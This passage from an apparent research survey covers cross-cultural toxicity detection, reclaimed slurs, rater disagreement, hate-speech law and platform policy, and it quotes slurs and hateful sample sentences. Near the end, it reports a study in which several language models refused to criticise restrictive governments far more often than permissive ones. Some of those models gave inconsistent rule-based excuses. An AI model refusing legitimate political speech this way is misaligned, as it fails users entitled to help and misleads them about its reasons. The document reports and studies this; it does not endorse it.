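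A correct translation may need a different label from the original because some taboos have no equivalent in the other language. In Quebec, the strongest swear words are the names of objects in a Catholic church, such as "tabernacle", which offends hardly anyone in English. A word can also be neutral in one country and insulting in another. "Coloured" is the name of an official population group in South Africa, and many people identify with it, but it is an offensive word for Black people in Britain and the United States.

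Terms for castes and sects are especially hard to translate. In India, the names of some Dalit castes, those at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, are both official categories and common insults. If a translator keeps such a name, most foreign readers won't understand it, but replacing it with the caste's traditional occupation removes the insult. An Arabic slur for Shia Muslims literally means "rejecters", which most English readers wouldn't recognise as sectarian abuse.

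Grammar can also be insulting. Korean has polite and plain verb forms, and a junior employee who uses the plain form to a manager may cause offence. Both forms of "Have you eaten?" have the same English translation. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists honorifics, switching between languages and local humour among the sources of error in current models.

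Translation can make harmless text look toxic too. In Persian, people often tell each other to die as a joke. *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2025) quotes a tweet that means "Ugh, die already! How much sugar did you add to it". Persian speakers labelled it neutral, but a classifier trained partly on tweets selected by keyword classified it as violent. Someone reading the English translation might also mistake it for violent language.

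*Aya Model* (2024) translated English prompts that Perspective had scored as non-toxic into 13 other languages and scored them again. In German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese, about 5 per cent more of them now counted as toxic. We can't tell from this whether the translations were ruder or Perspective was stricter in those languages. Either way, prompts that are harmless in English may not be a fair starting point for comparing how toxic a model is in English and in German.

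### Borrowing a classifier from another language

Translating text into English is still useful when classifiers that support the original language do worse. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of finding toxic text in 17 languages, from Amharic to Ukrainian. One method translated each text for an English classifier, and the other gave the original to a classifier that supported its language. People had labelled all the texts in the original language, so the test compared both methods with local judgement.

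The best combination of translation and a classifier beat the best ready-made classifier in 13 of 16 languages. But where a classifier had been trained on the same kind of text in the same language, translation did better in only three of seven. Translation also helped more in languages with plenty of web text and good translation systems, so speakers of small languages, who have the fewest classifiers, gain least from it.

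Bell and colleagues measured how reliably a classifier scores a toxic text above a harmless one, which doesn't require a threshold for calling a text toxic. A classifier could therefore rank a translated text correctly but still label it differently from local readers. The labels also came from separate datasets with different definitions of toxicity or hate speech, so the overall trend is more reliable than the result for any one language.

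A developer can avoid translation by training a classifier in one language and hoping it works in another. Bokaei and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3 on 8,050 labelled posts in English, Arabic or Indonesian, then tested how well it found hate speech in Persian tweets. They measured this by F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.

| Training data | F1 for hate speech in Persian |
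|---|---|
| English | 57 |
| Arabic | 81 |
| Indonesian | 86 |
| Arabic and Indonesian | 93 |

Arabic's advantage over English could be linguistic, because Arabic shares a script and many words with Persian. Indonesian worked even better than Arabic, although it is unrelated to Persian and uses the Latin alphabet. Bokaei and colleagues attribute this to culture. Hate speech in the Persian, Arabic and Indonesian data was often about religion and politics, while the English data had more attacks on ethnic groups and on people's sexual orientation.

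This explanation is plausible, but each language had only one dataset. Looking for different targets when collecting the English posts, or using a different definition of hate, could have produced the same result without any cultural difference. English also did better on other kinds of toxic text than on hate speech, with an F1 of 77 for vulgar tweets compared with 82 for Arabic. The problem may therefore lie mainly in whom people attack, which varies more from place to place than swearing does.

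When the same researchers translated the Persian training data into English, Llama 3's average score across violence, vulgarity and hate fell from 60 to 48. They blame poor translation of informal tweets, but the test tweets were still in Persian, so part of the drop may come from training in one language and testing in another.

Newer models still predict local judgements poorly. Šuppa and Kopčan tested how well ten commercial models could predict the local labels in RTP-LX for toxicity and seven related categories. On their scale, a perfect prediction scores 1, and always giving each label's average frequency in that language scores 0. No model could come close to 1, because a label that depends on three people is partly a matter of chance. But the best model scored 0.071, only slightly better than giving the averages, and six of the ten did worse than that baseline, scoring below 0.

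### What a country average hides

A national or regional average can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. In D3CODE, agreement between raters from the same region was between 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 is full agreement, while agreement with raters from other regions was between 0.09 and 0.11. The comments were contentious, which may explain some of the disagreement, but raters agreed hardly any more with people from their own region than with people from elsewhere. A filter adjusted to "Latin American" norms would therefore still conflict with the judgements of many Latin Americans.

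The samples also leave out many people in each country. D3CODE's 366 Nigerians and 444 Indians were all confident readers of English with internet access, and people who speak only Hausa or Bhojpuri may have different norms. Jiang and colleagues translated their survey into only one language per country, so the Indian sample included only people who could answer in Hindi. Lee and colleagues treated Singapore as one culture, although they note that its Chinese, Malay and Indian residents may judge posts differently.

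*Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) examines hate speech in three of Singapore's language communities. The targeted groups differed sharply between languages, but the ways writers presented them as a threat and the moral values they appealed to differed much less. However, language models labelled the posts, and a model that applies the same ideas to every language could make the posts look more alike than they are.

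Davani and colleagues left caste out of their analysis because they wanted categories that people recognise in every region. Their Indian ratings therefore can't show whether Dalit and upper-caste readers judge the same caste insult differently.

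## How judgements differ between social groups, and the case of reclaimed slurs

In a national panel, outsiders usually outnumber the people a comment is about, so a majority vote can hide what those people think. *ModelCitizens* recruited 828 people in the United States to rate short posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5. A score above 3 counted as toxic.

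The researchers took 2,520 posts, such as "All asians love kung fu movies", from a collection that a language model had written. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write fictional Reddit threads around these posts, some hostile and some harmless. After removing the implausible threads, they had 4,302 posts with context, for a total of 6,822 posts and about 40,000 ratings.

### Harm that outsiders miss or overstate

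Insiders and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5 per cent of the posts. *ModelCitizens* divides these cases into "missed harm", where only the insiders considered a post toxic, and "amplified harm", where only the outsiders did. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially in posts about women and LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common in posts about Asian people. The two were more evenly balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

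Some of this disagreement must be chance, because there were only three people on each side. If 30 per cent of both insiders and outsiders would call a post toxic, the majority verdicts of three people picked at random from each group will still differ about a third of the time. But chance alone would produce missed and amplified harm equally often, so it can't explain why outsiders were too strict about some groups and too lenient about another. The researchers suggest that Americans have become especially alert to offence against women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, although they didn't test this.

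Adding a conversation brought insiders' and outsiders' judgements closer together on posts about Asian and Black people, but moved them further apart on posts about the other six groups. Labels on posts about Muslims, women and Black people more often changed from harmless to toxic, while labels on posts about the other groups more often changed from toxic to harmless. Because GPT-4o was instructed to make each thread either hostile or harmless, we can't infer how often real conversations would change a label.

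### News comments and raters from the groups discussed

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues selected 25,500 comments from news sites. A third mentioned Black people, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. Five African Americans, five LGBTQ Americans and five Americans who belonged to neither group rated every comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic".

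The average rating of the African American raters differed from that of the control group by at least one point for 12.4 per cent of comments, and that of the LGBTQ raters did so for 12.5 per cent. In both cases, 71 per cent of these comments mentioned a social group, compared with about 49 per cent of the comments on which the averages were identical. The raters' social group therefore seems to matter most for comments about people's identities.

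However, these disagreements went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. The odds of calling a comment toxic were only about 4 per cent higher for LGBTQ raters than for the control group, and African American raters didn't differ significantly from the control group. The groups still judged individual comments differently, so making a classifier generally stricter or more lenient would not correct for their disagreements.

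Raters from different social groups can judge the same comment in opposite ways. One commenter pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control group did. Another commenter complained sarcastically that a white man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill instead of a terrorist. All five control raters called this toxic, and no African American rater did. Four of the five control raters also called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ rater did. Goyal and colleagues took these examples from the hundred comments with the largest differences, so such complete reversals are rare.

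### Age, gender and the words in a text

Being a woman or being over 60 might make somebody a stricter rater in general, or only of certain texts. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tried to separate these possibilities by reanalysing four English datasets, including D3CODE, the 21-country collection. They combined data on the raters with more than 300 features of the texts, such as length and the number of hateful words. Their statistical method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so only the clearest remain.

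Age, gender and ethnicity had no consistent effect on ratings by themselves in any of the datasets. Effects were clearer when one of these traits was considered together with the text's content or another trait of the rater. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older raters more than younger ones. In D3CODE, women may have given higher ratings than men to texts with slurs related to prostitution. Age could also raise or lower ratings depending on the rater's politics.

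These results are a poor basis for predicting how a new group of raters will behave. When Maurer and colleagues split D3CODE's raters into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects appeared in both. The two datasets they analysed in full shared only one effect, which was higher ratings for texts with more negative words. Their method may also have removed some small but real effects. They recommend choosing raters to suit the text, for example by asking many women of different backgrounds about slurs against women. This approach clearly suits reclaimed slurs, since insiders know how their own group uses the word.

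### How a slur comes to be reclaimed

Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, traces how a slur gains a new meaning. At first the word is only an insult, but then some members of the targeted group echo it to mock the people who use it seriously. In an example from the philosopher Claudia Bianchi, a gay man is talking with a gay friend about a new colleague, Tom, and uses the f-slur to say he is sure that Tom is gay. He is also ridiculing the idea that gay men deserve contempt. A straight colleague with the same attitude can't safely make this remark, because anyone who overhears it may take it for ordinary abuse.

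At this stage the word still has its old meaning. That changes when group members start using it for themselves and others copy them, until the new use becomes a convention. Outsiders may then adopt the new meaning, as they did with "gay", or recognise it but not use the word themselves, as with the n-word.

Social groups may also change a slur's meaning. In the 1980s, "queer" was a common and hurtful slur for gay and trans people. At New York's Pride parade in 1990, activists handed out flyers that urged people to reclaim the word as a form of resistance and included lines such as "Straight people are your enemy". The wider public later adopted "queer" as a much milder umbrella term.

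Robin Jeshion, in *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), distinguishes two main kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, people use the word publicly to show pride in belonging to the group, and present it to everyone as a suitable name, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, they use the word among themselves to express companionship in the face of oppression, and outsiders generally may not use it. The n-word is the standard example. According to research that Jusińska cites, enslaved Africans in America used it for one another as fellow survivors, and young people in the hip-hop community later popularised the form ending in "-a". Many Black Americans still oppose any use of the word.

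Once "queer" has become an ordinary name, a filter can usually treat it as harmless without knowing who wrote the text, but it can't do the same with the n-word.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested whether language models could recognise harmless uses of slurs. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates, with a blank in place of the slur, and filled the blanks with eight slurs. Six transgender and non-binary raters judged whether the texts would be harmful if written by an insider and if written by an outsider. The large language models did worst on texts that showed signs that the author was an insider, with an F1 of 0.24 or less.

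Those models are now outdated, and the test was hard because the researchers had selected tweets that another classifier scored as highly toxic. The instructions also made raters likely to judge insiders leniently, because most of the listed harms, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, counted only if the author was an outsider.

### Insiders who disagree about slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, left more of this judgement to the raters. ("IYKYK" stands for "if you know, you know".) They collected 300 posts, 100 each with the f-word, the n-word and the b-word, and recruited 21 people from the LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities that have reclaimed these words. Six rated the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts. The raters said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and how it was being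 used. They also said whether they would want a moderation program to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

Overall agreement was only 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. The table shows results for some of the questions. The percentages exclude questions that raters skipped.

| | F-word | N-word | B-word |
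|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the slur is derogatory | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on the kind of reclamation, if any | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Agreement on reporting an insider's post | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement on reporting an outsider's post | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| "Report" answers, insider author | 29% | 24% | 41% |
| "Report" answers, outsider author | 56% | 54% | 56% |

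When respondents assumed that the author was an outsider, the share of "report" answers roughly doubled for the f-word and more than doubled for the n-word. The change was smaller for the b-word, which fits its wide use. People of every gender now say it, and it appears in the names of restaurants and a lip balm.

Knowing the author's identity would therefore change many verdicts, but it wouldn't make insiders agree. For the n-word, their agreement about outsiders' posts was slightly below chance, possibly because raters followed different rules. One rater might report every outsider who uses the word while another reports none, so they would disagree on every such post even though each applies a rule consistently.

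Other disagreements came from missing context. One post said, "b\*tches want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who made the album *Lemonade*, and another found it nonsensical, so they labelled the slur's use in opposite ways. Some f-word posts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog.

Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven of the raters. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because it seemed to belong mainly to gay men who aren't trans. This person is an insider if the community is defined as "LGBTQIA+ people", but feels like an outsider to the word. Two raters from the women's community first knew the b-word as misogynistic and learned of its reclaimed use later, through college, social media and other communities. An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs, such as the f-word, more often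 than the n-word. Another heard more malice in the n-word when it ended in "-er" than when it ended in "-a".

Chance and colleagues do not claim that their figures represent whole communities. They recruited raters through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people in AI research, and only 21 of the 54 people who completed the screening form finished the task. Some raters spoke English as a second language and may have missed slang. Raters had written definitions but no training, and training might have raised agreement. Each slur had only six or nine raters, so the exact figures could easily change if the study were repeated.

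Despite these limits, the raters' disagreement is evidence against the idea that each community has a single view. The raters shared a profession or an interest in it, so they had more in common than members of the wider communities do. Training could bring their judgements closer together, but partly by teaching them to apply the researchers' rule instead of their own.

### Perspective and the identity of the author

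Perspective gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared its score for "identity attack", which is separate from its score for general toxicity, with the share of raters who wanted to report each post. If Perspective gave a post 0.70 and one in six raters wanted to report it, the gap was 0.53. A smaller average gap means the scores were closer to the raters' judgements.

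| | Average gap, insider author | Average gap, outsider author |
|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All posts | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the raters' judgements of outsiders than of insiders. No post with the word scored below 0.40. An excited remark that somebody had "doubled down" was among the posts that Perspective rated far more harshly than the raters did when the author was an insider. A Black user who writes the n-word to friends would therefore tend to get a score that fits an outsider's use of it. For the f-word, Perspective's scores were equally far from the raters' judgements of insiders and outsiders. Perspective gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes, but nearly zero to a crude sexual remark about gay men that every rater would have reported if an outsider had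 written it.

The comparison isn't exact, because raters answered a question about reporting hate speech, while Perspective estimates whether readers would see an identity attack. Someone may recognise an attack but not want a program to report it. This difference could enlarge the gaps, but it doesn't easily explain why the n-word gap was three times as large for insider authors as for outsiders.

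A program could try to guess the author's identity. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that did so for a competition on detecting reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. The system estimated from a tweet and the user's biography whether the author was LGBTQ+, then combined this estimate with a hate speech classifier. On Italian and Spanish tweets, it did about as well as a strong classifier that didn't use the estimate. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes another entry, reports that in English its system confused reclamation with irony and hypothetical remarks, while in Italian it often missed slurs that insiders used to express intimacy or humour.

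Chance and colleagues oppose guessing authors' identities, even to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance. Their results also suggest that even correct guesses wouldn't be enough, because about a quarter of the answers on insiders' n-word posts still favoured reporting them. A program would have to decide which insiders' judgements to follow.

### The case for insiders' labels

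A developer who asks "the community" about reclaimed slurs will get several answers, and a majority vote among group members will overrule some of them. One interviewee said that removing a post may protect one member of the group but harm others who use the word for their own reasons.

But insiders who disagree with one another can still notice things that outsiders overlook, as all five African American raters did with the remark about the killer's race. *ModelCitizens* tested whether this makes insiders' labels more useful for training by training a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, separately on three sets of labels for 6,153 posts. It then tested each version on 669 other posts, treating the insiders' labels as correct.

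| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Insiders and outsiders combined | 74.9% |
| Insiders | 75.2% |

Insiders' labels gave the best result, but they beat outsiders' labels by only about 19 posts, which could be partly luck. The test also favoured insiders' labels, since insiders supplied the answers counted as correct. Combining both groups' labels worked almost as well as using insiders' alone, so the results support including insiders but give little reason to exclude everyone else.

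The trained model also did better than existing tools. Perspective scored 58.6 per cent, OpenAI's moderation service 63.6 per cent and the best general-purpose model in the comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini, 69.7 per cent. About 60 per cent of the posts in the dataset were harmless, so a program that flagged nothing would have scored about as well as Perspective. Perspective and OpenAI's service mostly failed by missing toxic posts, although the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for Perspective made such misses more likely. The same classifier can therefore flag friendly uses of slurs while missing insults that contain no slur.

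Goyal and colleagues had less consistent results when they trained a classifier on each group's labels and measured how often it scored a toxic text above a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of sentences designed to test hate speech classifiers, the version trained on LGBTQ raters' labels scored 0.79, the control group's version 0.75 and the African American raters' version 0.71. On ordinary news comments, the order was reversed, with scores of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. Neither test used labels from raters specially recruited from the groups discussed, so a classifier's score could fall when its judgements matched those of the people a comment was about.

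## Political disagreement, law and company rules

Members of the same social group can hold opposite beliefs about race, free speech or swearing, and these beliefs affect how they rate a text. In a US study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African-American English (AAE), and five contained swear words but were otherwise harmless. The raters then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, such as how harmful they thought hate speech was. One set of questions measured racist beliefs, meaning resentment of minorities or denial that racial inequality exists.

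### Racial attitudes and ratings

The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. This correlation was strong, at −0.57, while the correlation for conservative politics was −0.44. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so racist beliefs could account for about a third of the differences between raters. The raters' own race mattered much less. On a five-point scale, Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 for offensiveness and white raters gave them 3.59.

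Part of this result is close to circular. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists may well agree with one of the posts, "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and few people call a statement racist if they agree with it. But such people also work as raters, so developers still have a problem.

The study's evidence on AAE is much weaker, although people often cite it on this point. The correlation between holding racist beliefs and finding the AAE posts racist was only 0.09, which explains less than 1 per cent of the variation. No attitude was significantly linked to finding the posts offensive. The posts contained no swear words, and one began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off".

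Sap and colleagues also had 173 people rate 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. This time conservatives found AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberals did, especially posts with the form of the n-word that ends in "-a". But many of these posts contained slurs or swear words, and conservatives had also been stricter about swearing in the 15-post study, so they may have objected to particular words more than to the dialect. Black and white raters did not differ significantly on AAE in either study.

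The researchers then compared the ratings of the 571 posts with Perspective's scores for them. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings from those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot.

### Where American partisans agree

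Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found that conservatives and liberals mostly want to protect the same groups from abuse, contrary to what these results suggest. In December 2023, they described hateful posts to 3,357 Americans and asked whether they would remove the posts if they ran the platform. They randomly varied the group attacked, the poster's party and occupation, and the severity of the post, from criticism to incitement.

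Overall, people chose to remove 60.4 per cent of posts against Black people, 58.6 per cent against Jews, 54.8 per cent against Palestinians and 54.6 per cent against white people. Both Republicans and Democrats prioritised removing anti-Black and antisemitic posts over anti-white ones, and both were stricter about more severe posts. Only Democrats prioritised removing anti-Palestinian posts over anti-white ones. The parties differed mainly in how much they would remove. Democrats were usually 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to remove a post, and the gap reached 25 points for dehumanising language.

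Each party also misjudged the other. Democrats thought Republicans would remove fewer anti-Black posts and more anti-white posts than they actually did.

Ross and colleagues found the same pattern among German raters, who ranked tweets similarly but set different thresholds. Solomon and colleagues' result is compatible with Sap and colleagues' because the two studies gave people different tasks. Solomon and colleagues told participants which group a post attacked and how severe it was, while Sap and colleagues' raters had to decide for themselves whether "Where is white history month?" was an attack. Americans of both parties may therefore agree that racist abuse is bad but disagree about which sentences are racist, which is what raters of training data have to decide.

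Conservatives are not always the more lenient raters. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 Americans label 1,000 posts about the 2024 presidential election, and raters further to the right labelled slightly more of them as hate speech. This is weak evidence because there were so few raters. The definition of hate speech was also unusual because it covered false statements that damage a person's reputation, so attacks on politicians could count.

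Models can learn political differences from the labels they are trained on. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) describes language models trained separately on the labels that Republicans, Democrats and independents gave to comments about LGBTQ+ people. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, but the one trained on Republicans' labels reproduced some of those raters' hostility to trans people.

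### One sentence under three sets of laws

Following the law may not let a developer avoid these disputes, because laws on hateful speech differ sharply even between democracies. They differ, for example, over a public post that says "Muslims should be deported" without threatening any particular person. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) included that sentence among the example posts they showed to Germans and Americans in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*.

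In the United States, the First Amendment protects the post. The leading case, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said in a filmed speech that Black people should be sent to Africa and Jews to Israel. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. True threats are also punishable, but American law has no general exception for hate speech.

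In Germany, the author could face prosecution under section 130 of the Criminal Code. It covers speech that could disturb the public peace and that incites hatred against a religious or ethnic group, calls for violent or arbitrary measures against it, or attacks its members' human dignity by insulting or maligning them. The penalty is three months to five years in prison. Deporting people, including German citizens, for their religion is plausibly an arbitrary measure, but a conviction is far from certain. In 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court overturned the convictions of far-right activists who had put up posters in Augsburg calling for the return of foreigners, because the lower courts had not shown that the posters denied foreigners' human dignity.

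A 2008 European Union Framework Decision requires member states, at a minimum, to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or origin, but their laws can still differ. States may restrict the offence to speech that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. They must cover attacks on a religion at least where these are a pretext for attacking an ethnic group, so a court might have to decide whether "Muslims" in a post really refers to Arabs or Turks.

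The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 adds duties for online platforms but no new definition of hate speech. Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state. Platforms must let users report such content and must give reasons when they remove a post. A platform can block a post in Germany and leave it visible in the United States, but a developer who deletes the same post from training data removes it from the model for users everywhere.

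Laws are also a poor guide to public opinion. Munzert and colleagues surveyed 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans in 2019, showing each person eight invented posts that varied in target, type and severity. Respondents in the two countries judged the posts similarly, despite the difference in their laws. Among those who saw "Women should be killed", 87 per cent of Germans and 83 per cent of Americans rated it very or extremely hateful. For "Women are just different from men", the figures were 5 and 2 per cent. People in both countries often supported deleting hateful posts. Few wanted the people who wrote them imprisoned or fired, even for extreme posts, although German law allows prison sentences for some speech of this kind.

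### The Rabat Plan's six factors

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the nearest thing to a worldwide legal standard. It requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that this article cannot restrict speech the US Constitution protects.

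Because countries interpreted "incitement" differently, the UN human rights office held expert workshops, which ended in Rabat, Morocco, in 2012. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action lists six factors for courts to consider before they treat speech as a crime: the social and political context, the speaker's standing, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm, including how soon it might follow.

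A court applying the test could reasonably acquit a pensioner and convict a minister for the same words, "Muslims should be deported". The pensioner posts them to twelve followers at a time without unrest, after an argument with a neighbour. The content is hostile, but the pensioner has no authority, few people see the post, and nobody is likely to act on it. The minister, in another country, says them on national radio while mobs are burning mosques. The minister's standing, the broadcast's reach and the likelihood of violence all favour prosecution, and the timing is evidence of intent.

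Judges in different countries therefore ask the same questions but can reach different answers. The test is also deliberately hard to meet. The Plan distinguishes three kinds of speech: criminal speech, speech that may justify a civil lawsuit, and speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. Most of what researchers call toxic, such as swearing and ordinary insults, falls into the last category or outside the Plan. A filter that receives only a sentence has information about just one of the test's six factors, the sentence's content and form.

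### Rules that change with politics

Platforms may ban far more speech than the law does, and they can change their rules overnight. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta loosened its rules for Facebook and Instagram and renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct". Users could now call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, but still not because of their religion or ethnicity. Meta cited political and religious debate about gender and sexual orientation as the reason for this exception. The statement "Gay people are mentally ill" thus became permitted, although its meaning and the people it hurts had not changed.

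Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, defended the changes in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025). He argued that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what politicians can say in Congress, and that the old rules had restricted legitimate debate on immigration and gender. Meta had also been removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals were mistakes. To reduce these errors, it decided to use automatic detection mainly for severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and to wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones.

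GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, objected that the new rules invited abuse of LGBTQ people, women and immigrants. Meta's Oversight Board, an expert body that the company set up and funds through a trust, said in April 2025 that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no prior assessment of their effect on human rights. Meta's error estimate is relevant to both sides, since wrongful removals also affect posts by minorities. But Meta could reduce those errors without allowing users to call gay people mentally ill. Whether to allow that is a separate decision about what the rules should forbid.

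Even a single company's rules do not settle individual cases. Meta left up a deepfake video in which a local British politician appeared to give views on immigration. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, finding that the video contained hate speech against refugees.

The US government has limited power to dictate such rules, though it can decide what it buys. Texas and Florida passed laws aimed at what they saw as platforms' discrimination against conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about those laws, the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make expressive choices when they moderate posts. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) explains in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that the First Amendment therefore protects those choices.

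Trump used that power in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models, and one of its examples is a model that would not misgender somebody even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GLAAD, by contrast, wants platforms to ban deliberate misgendering as a form of hate. A developer who filters out deliberate misgendering may satisfy GLAAD but be unsure whether the filter counts as a partisan judgement under the order.

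The government has since looked beyond its own purchases, with the Federal Trade Commission asking in July 2026 for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) considers this concern speculative and contrasts it with a problem the Oversight Board documented in the same month.

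### Models that refuse to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether language models treat criticism of some governments as less acceptable than criticism of others. It compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026, researchers sent seven requests about each place to ten models from six companies. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for an argument or limerick in favour of violence.

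Each request named one of four targets, such as "the King" or the government in general, and the researchers repeated it five times. They collected 13,524 responses, all in English and obtained from an Australian internet address. A program sorted these into refusals and answers, matching human judgement on 97 per cent of a test sample. A limerick that praised its target, or did not criticise it, counted as a refusal.

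On average, the models refused 14 per cent of requests to criticise the permissive governments and 34 per cent of requests to criticise the restrictive ones, but the rates differed widely between models. The table covers the eight models for which the Board gives both figures.

| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
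| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals cited a rule against targeting any political leader, which it had not followed for Trump or Charles. Gemini 3 Pro's responses sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

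The other requests showed no such gap. For both sets of governments, models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time and refused more than 90 per cent of requests involving violence.

The Board does not claim that the laws caused the refusals. Models may have picked up caution from their training data, or developers may have introduced it in later training, deliberately or not. Taiwan complicates any simple explanation because it strongly protects speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Perhaps the models treated anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive. The sample is also small, at ten places. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive governments, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27. Developers have also released newer models since. Still, two models refused none of these requests, so the refusals were avoidable.

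Refusals of this kind can fail the same people as toxicity filters, though the two are different. A Thai exile in Brisbane can legally print a flyer against the Thai monarchy, but a model may be less likely to help with it than with a flyer against the British king. The Board also filed freedom of information requests in five countries to find out whether governments had asked for such limits. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) reports that all five were declined.

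Companies are also using language models to judge users' posts. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced models to enforce its rules. In October, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a study of this practice and asked for public comments. The Board hopes for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and better moderation in languages with little training data. Its concerns include bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. The Board has had confidential access to Meta's system but has not published findings.

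The first responses reflect the wider dispute. CyberWell, an organisation that tracks antisemitism online, asked for more attention to context and for consistent action against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hate. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), Jillian York and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already repeated an older demand that automated moderation be transparent and easy to appeal.

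### The cases for narrow and broad definitions

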